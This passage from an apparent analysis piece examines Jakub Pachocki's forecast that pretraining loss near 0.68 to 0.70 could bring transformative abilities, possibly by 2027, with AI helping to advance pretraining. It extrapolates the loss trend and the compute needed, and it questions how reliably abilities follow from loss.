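Pachocki leans towards that alternative. According to the overfeed.news summary, he observed that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce ground-breaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a similar surge of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica reports that, in this forecast, AI itself would contribute to those advances. Better pretraining would then produce the models that make the next improvements to pretraining.

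The date is consistent with the recent trend. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the rate before February 2026, it would not reach 0.70 until the spring of 2028, and 0.68 a year later. With a floor of 0.5 and α = 0.15, reaching a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 takes 2.7 to 5.4 times the unreleased model's effective compute, which is not a large step for a leading company.

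It is much less certain that the abilities will arrive with the loss. Pachocki's main evidence is the surge in mathematics, where results are often much easier to check than ideas about pretraining. A model that proves theorems may still choose poor experiments. In a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematics results are a good reason to take the possibility of rapid pretraining advances seriously, but the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess.
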